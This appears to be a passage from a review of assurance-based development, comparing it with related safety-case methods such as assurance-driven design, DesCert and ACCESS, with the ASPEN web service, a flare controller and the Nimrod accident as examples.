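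Knight described the weaknesses as "many and subtle" and said the team had not expected some of them. If the later review revealed the unexpected ones, then building the argument alongside the software had not been enough to expose them. Knight advised developers to search deliberately for the points in an argument where doubt remains.

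## How others received the method and took similar routes

Researchers mostly cite the 2007 paper on ABD for the general idea that an assurance case should influence design. Later projects applied that idea with their own methods. No known published account describes a company, or a research group outside the University of Virginia, building a system with ABD. Companies often keep their assurance cases confidential, so the method may have had users who never wrote about it.

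### Two citations and a web service

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, cites the paper for the aim of having a safety case drive a system's design instead of documenting an existing one. He co-wrote a 2011 paper on safety arguments with Knight and Graydon, so his citation is weak evidence that the idea spread beyond their collaborators.

Kuramitsu (2015), in *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, mentions ABD only as related work, but his project is relevant to it because the participants wrote an assurance case while they built and ran a real service. The service was ASPEN, a website where students write and submit programming exercises. Kuramitsu hired one firm to develop it and another to operate it. Over two years and 40 revisions, the case grew from 4 GSN elements to 134.

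The participants had never used assurance cases, but an hour's lecture on GSN was enough for them to take part. They spent the most effort on evidence. The developer ran many functional tests, as usual, but the results did little to support claims about properties such as reliability. Graydon, Knight and Strunk had warned of this mismatch, and it arose here even though the team was writing the case during development.

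The case also came too late to change one design decision. The developer claimed that the system would never lose students' work, and gave as evidence that the work was stored in a version-control repository. The operator pointed out that a disk could fail. There was no time left to change the storage design, so the operator agreed to make regular backups. In ABD, the developers would have considered the evidence for that claim before choosing how to store the work.

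### Assurance-driven design

The closest parallel to ABD came from the Open University at about the same time. Hall and Rapanotti's *Assurance-Driven Design* (2008) applies their approach to a safety-critical part of an aircraft. They had issued a version of the paper as a technical report in 2007, and their expanded 2009 paper explains the logic behind the approach.

Hall and Rapanotti write a design problem as *W*, *S* ⊢ *R*. *W* describes the relevant part of the world, *R* is the requirement, and *S* is the solution that the developers have to find. At each step, the developers replace a problem with one or more new problems and give a justification, *J*, for doing so. If they solve the new problems and have arguments *AA*₁ to *AA*ₙ that those solutions are adequate, the argument for the original problem is:

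*AA*₁ ∧ … ∧ *AA*ₙ ∧ *J*

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single unsolved problem leaves the whole argument incomplete.

One of their examples is a controller that releases decoy flares from a military aircraft to protect it from missiles. *W* contains the pilot, the aircraft's defence system, the flare dispenser and a system that reports the aircraft's status. *S* is the controller, which commands the dispenser to select and fire a flare. *R* is that the controller releases flares safely.

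In most design work, engineers divide up the problem and then defend the division. Hall and Rapanotti reverse the order: the developers first determine what justification they need and then look for a new problem that fits it. An invented first step for the flare controller shows why this matters. Suppose the regulator wants assurance that a software fault can't fire a flare while the aircraft is on the ground. The developers might decide that the most convincing justification would be a separate interlock, which blocks the firing command unless the aircraft is airborne and the pilot has consented. That gives them two problems to solve:

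- design a small interlock, which they could prove correct;
- design the larger program that selects and fires flares, which would need less rigorous evidence on this point.

The developers then have to show in *J* that every firing command passes through the interlock and that the "airborne" signal is reliable. If the signal can be wrong during maintenance, the justification fails before anyone has written the program. If the developers had started with a single program for everything, their argument would have had to cover all of it.

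Developers using ABD work in a slightly different order, listing candidate designs and then comparing the evidence each would provide. In practice the two orders may be hard to tell apart, because both start from the claim that needs support. A more important difference is that Hall and Rapanotti require someone, such as the customer or the regulator, to confirm the description of the problem before the developers explore solutions. If a solution later shows that the description was wrong, the developers go back and correct it. They also keep their abandoned designs as a record.

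The main example in the 2009 paper is a part-time research degree taught online, which more than 50 people had to approve in some way. Hall and Rapanotti report that even non-technical managers could follow the notation, although the full diagrams soon became unwieldy. Rapanotti managed the project, so this favourable result is a self-assessment, like the results for ABD.

Hall and Rapanotti considered ABD "still rather preliminary" and not yet ready for meaningful comparison with their own work. They based this on Strunk and Knight's 2008 journal paper and did not cite the DSN paper. They also wrote that their approach appeared to be unique in letting the assurance argument drive development, which the DSN paper contradicts. They thanked Knight in their acknowledgements, so the two groups were in contact, but they probably arrived at the idea separately. The idea was already in circulation.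 The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) also proposed starting development from explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in every respect.

### DesCert and ACCESS

In the two Virginia cases, people had to work out by hand what evidence they needed and whether it still held after a change. Two later projects automate much of this work.

*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes a project by SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington for DARPA, the American defence research agency. The team calls its approach assurance-driven development and makes the assurance argument the primary objective. Its tools automate the production of evidence. Engineers write requirements in a restricted language, and one tool generates tests from them and reports gaps and contradictions. Other tools check the design, build the program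 and analyse the code. The team tried the approach on software that helps a small drone recover from failures such as a low battery or a lost GPS signal.

DesCert's architecture tool also supplies proved facts that developers can use in their arguments. One of them concerns a problem that the runway monitor had, which is how to recognise that data have stopped arriving. Suppose component *m* sends messages to component *n*, and both run at roughly regular intervals. If *n* sees no new message for *k* of its own periods in a row, it can conclude that *m* has failed, provided that:

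*k* × min(*n*) > *D* + max(*m*)

Here min(*n*) is the shortest period of *n*, max(*m*) is the longest period of *m*, and *D* is the longest message delay. If both components run every 90 to 110 milliseconds and a message takes up to 50, the right-hand side is 160. Two silent periods last at least 180 milliseconds, so *k* = 2 is enough. The guarantee depends on the platform keeping to these limits, and the tool adds runtime checks to detect when it does not.

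Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, focus on keeping the case consistent with the evidence. Their method has seven steps, from planning the case to evaluating it while the system is running. Their software links each item of evidence to the model, spreadsheet or proof it came from, and attaches a rule for checking it. A rule could confirm, for example, that a calculated failure rate is still below its limit. When an engineer reruns the checks after a change, the software marks the parts of the case that no longer hold. During operation, it can feed live data into the case and report whether the case's assumptions are still true, but it does not control the system.

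Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with an underwater vehicle. A safety component between the operator and the autopilot steers the vehicle away from hazards, for instance when it gets too close to an obstacle. The assurance case has one module for the whole vehicle and one for each of its four main parts. They withheld some details for confidentiality.

Neither project credits ABD. *DesCert* and *ACCESS* do not cite the 2007 paper, although the 69 references in *ACCESS* include an earlier paper by Knight and others on fallacies in safety arguments. The assurance case also has less influence on the choice of design in these projects than in ABD. In ACCESS, engineers model the architecture first and then create the case to match, although they can repeat the steps. DesCert's developers start with an architecture framework chosen because it makes arguments easier in general. In ABD, developers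 would compare architectures against the particular goal they must meet.

Automation would have helped with some of the weaknesses in the heart pump's argument, such as poor version tracking, but it can't determine whether a rule is the right one. If someone set the limit on a failure rate too high, a spreadsheet value below that limit would still pass the check.

### Growing the case with the system

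Hawkins expects developers to build the safety case alongside the system and keep updating it as long as the system is in use. His method has six stages. The developers write one level of the argument, look for possible flaws in it, decide how to deal with them and make the changes, then repeat this for the next level. People who did not write the case review it at suitable points. After that, the system's operators watch for changes and new evidence that could undermine it.

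Hawkins illustrates this proposal with a simple example and says it needs further validation, so it does not prove what regulators now demand. The advice has moved close to what Graydon, Knight and Strunk recommended, but Hawkins reports that some organisations still leave the safety case until the end of the project.

ASPEN shows why the updates matter. The context for its top goal was an assumed 100 students submitting work from home, with at most five connected at once. When a class of 40 used the service together, the server went down. The operator first suspected a bug and took three weeks to find that traffic had risen too quickly for the system to add servers. The case had included a claim that the servers could scale, but the operator had never tested it with real traffic.

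### Objections

ABD requires developers to do a lot of work on the argument while the design is still changing, and some of that work will be wasted. In the ASPEN project, neither firm wanted to spend extra resources on evidence. The usual reply is that problems cost more when they are found late. Shankar and colleagues write that gaps found during certification are likely to be too expensive to fix. Suppose, for illustration, that ABD adds 5% to the cost of a project and a late redesign adds 40%. ABD then pays for itself if it prevents at least one redesign in every eight projects. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it does. The extra cost should be lower where a regulator requires an assurance case, because the team would have to write most of the argument anyway.

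A team that is still discovering what to build may lack the requirements and the given architecture that ABD starts from, and a change to the top goal can disrupt everything below it. Developers can revise the case, and Hall and Rapanotti's method makes such revisions a normal part of the work. But writing assumptions down early helps only if somebody challenges them. ASPEN's mistaken assumption was stated in the context of the top goal, where everyone could see it, and it remained there until the server failed.

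Requiring a convincing argument for every choice may discourage creativity by leading teams to prefer familiar designs. DesCert makes this preference explicit in its advice to avoid features that lack simple, easily checked arguments. This can be a good rule, and Shankar and colleagues support it with the case of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a duct that carried air at 470°C. A requirement to keep fuel away from hot pipes is easy to argue for and to check, and it would have ruled out that design. The preference for familiar designs is a bigger problem with new technologies, whose benefits may be real before anyone knows how to argue for them. ABD reduces the problem by having developers consider options outside their own experience, but they would still have to reject a promising option that produced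 too little evidence.

Nancy Leveson, with whom Knight had published the 1986 experiment, has criticised safety cases in papers since 2011. As Hawkins summarises her view, safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She also objects to cases that developers write after the fact or treat as paperwork. Hawkins notes that the official review of the Nimrod accident found similar faults in the aircraft's safety case, which had missed the main dangers.

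ABD addresses the timing directly. It does less about the bias, because its developers still begin with a claim that the system is dependable and look for ways to support it. They check each piece of argument for fallacies, but an argument can be free of fallacies and omit a hazard. They may also become attached to their early choices. Hawkins's method requires developers to look for counter-evidence before they extend the argument. He applies it to an insulin pump, with results such as these:

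| Possible flaw in the argument | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Argue that qualified engineers wrote the document and others reviewed it |
| People may not use the pump as planned | Add claims about training and audits, with evidence to follow once the pump is in use |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Justify how the team found the hazards, and set up a way for users to report new ones |
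| The list omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials | Add the hazard and a new goal to address it |

The people looking for flaws here are still the ones who wrote the argument, so Hawkins also wants an independent review. In ASPEN, the operator, who would have to deal with any defects, raised nine objections to the developer's claims. The users raised almost none to the operator's claims, because they trusted his expertise and lacked their own. The claims they did not challenge included the untested one about scaling. This is only one project, but it suggests that reviewers need both a reason to find faults and enough knowledge to find them.

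### Judging whether an argument is strong enough

For Hall and Rapanotti, developers have done enough when the argument convinces the people who must approve the system. They even define the least that the developers still have to show at any moment, which they call the weakest pre-justification, *J*wpj. If *IAA* is the incomplete argument so far and *S* now stands for a person who must approve the system, then for any further justification *K*:

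(*K* ∧ *IAA* convinces *S*) ⇒ (*K* ⇒ *J*wpj)

Anything that would complete the argument to that person's satisfaction must include at least *J*wpj. Hall and Rapanotti regard this as only of theoretical interest for now. It also defines success as persuasion, and people can be persuaded of false things. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, was good enough to get its refuelling system certified.

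Calculating confidence can give implausible results of the kind Graydon and Holloway found, even though it may seem more objective. Suppose a team scores its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1 and takes the average. For the runway monitor, it gives 0.2 to the claim that the software detects frozen positions and 0.99 to nine other claims. The average is 0.91, which hides a probably fatal gap. Multiplying the scores avoids that, but the result then depends on how finely the team divides its claims. Two claims at 0.95 give 0.90. If the team splits one of them into five more detailed claims, each also at 0.95, the product falls to 0.74, although the system and the evidence are the same.

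Shankar and colleagues suggest judging an argument by how easily a sceptical reviewer could find any flaw in it. For example, to show that two programs on one computer will not interfere with each other, developers could analyse every use of memory by both programs or rely on a separation kernel, a small piece of software that keeps programs apart. The kernel argument is easier to challenge, because a failure of the kernel in any other product would count against it, so there is more reason to trust it if no one finds a flaw.

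Shankar and colleagues do not quantify this quality, but researchers could measure part of it by planting errors in arguments and counting how many the reviewers find. The test would miss any kind of error that nobody thought to plant, just as the reviewers of ASPEN's case did not think to ask what would happen when a whole class logged in at once.
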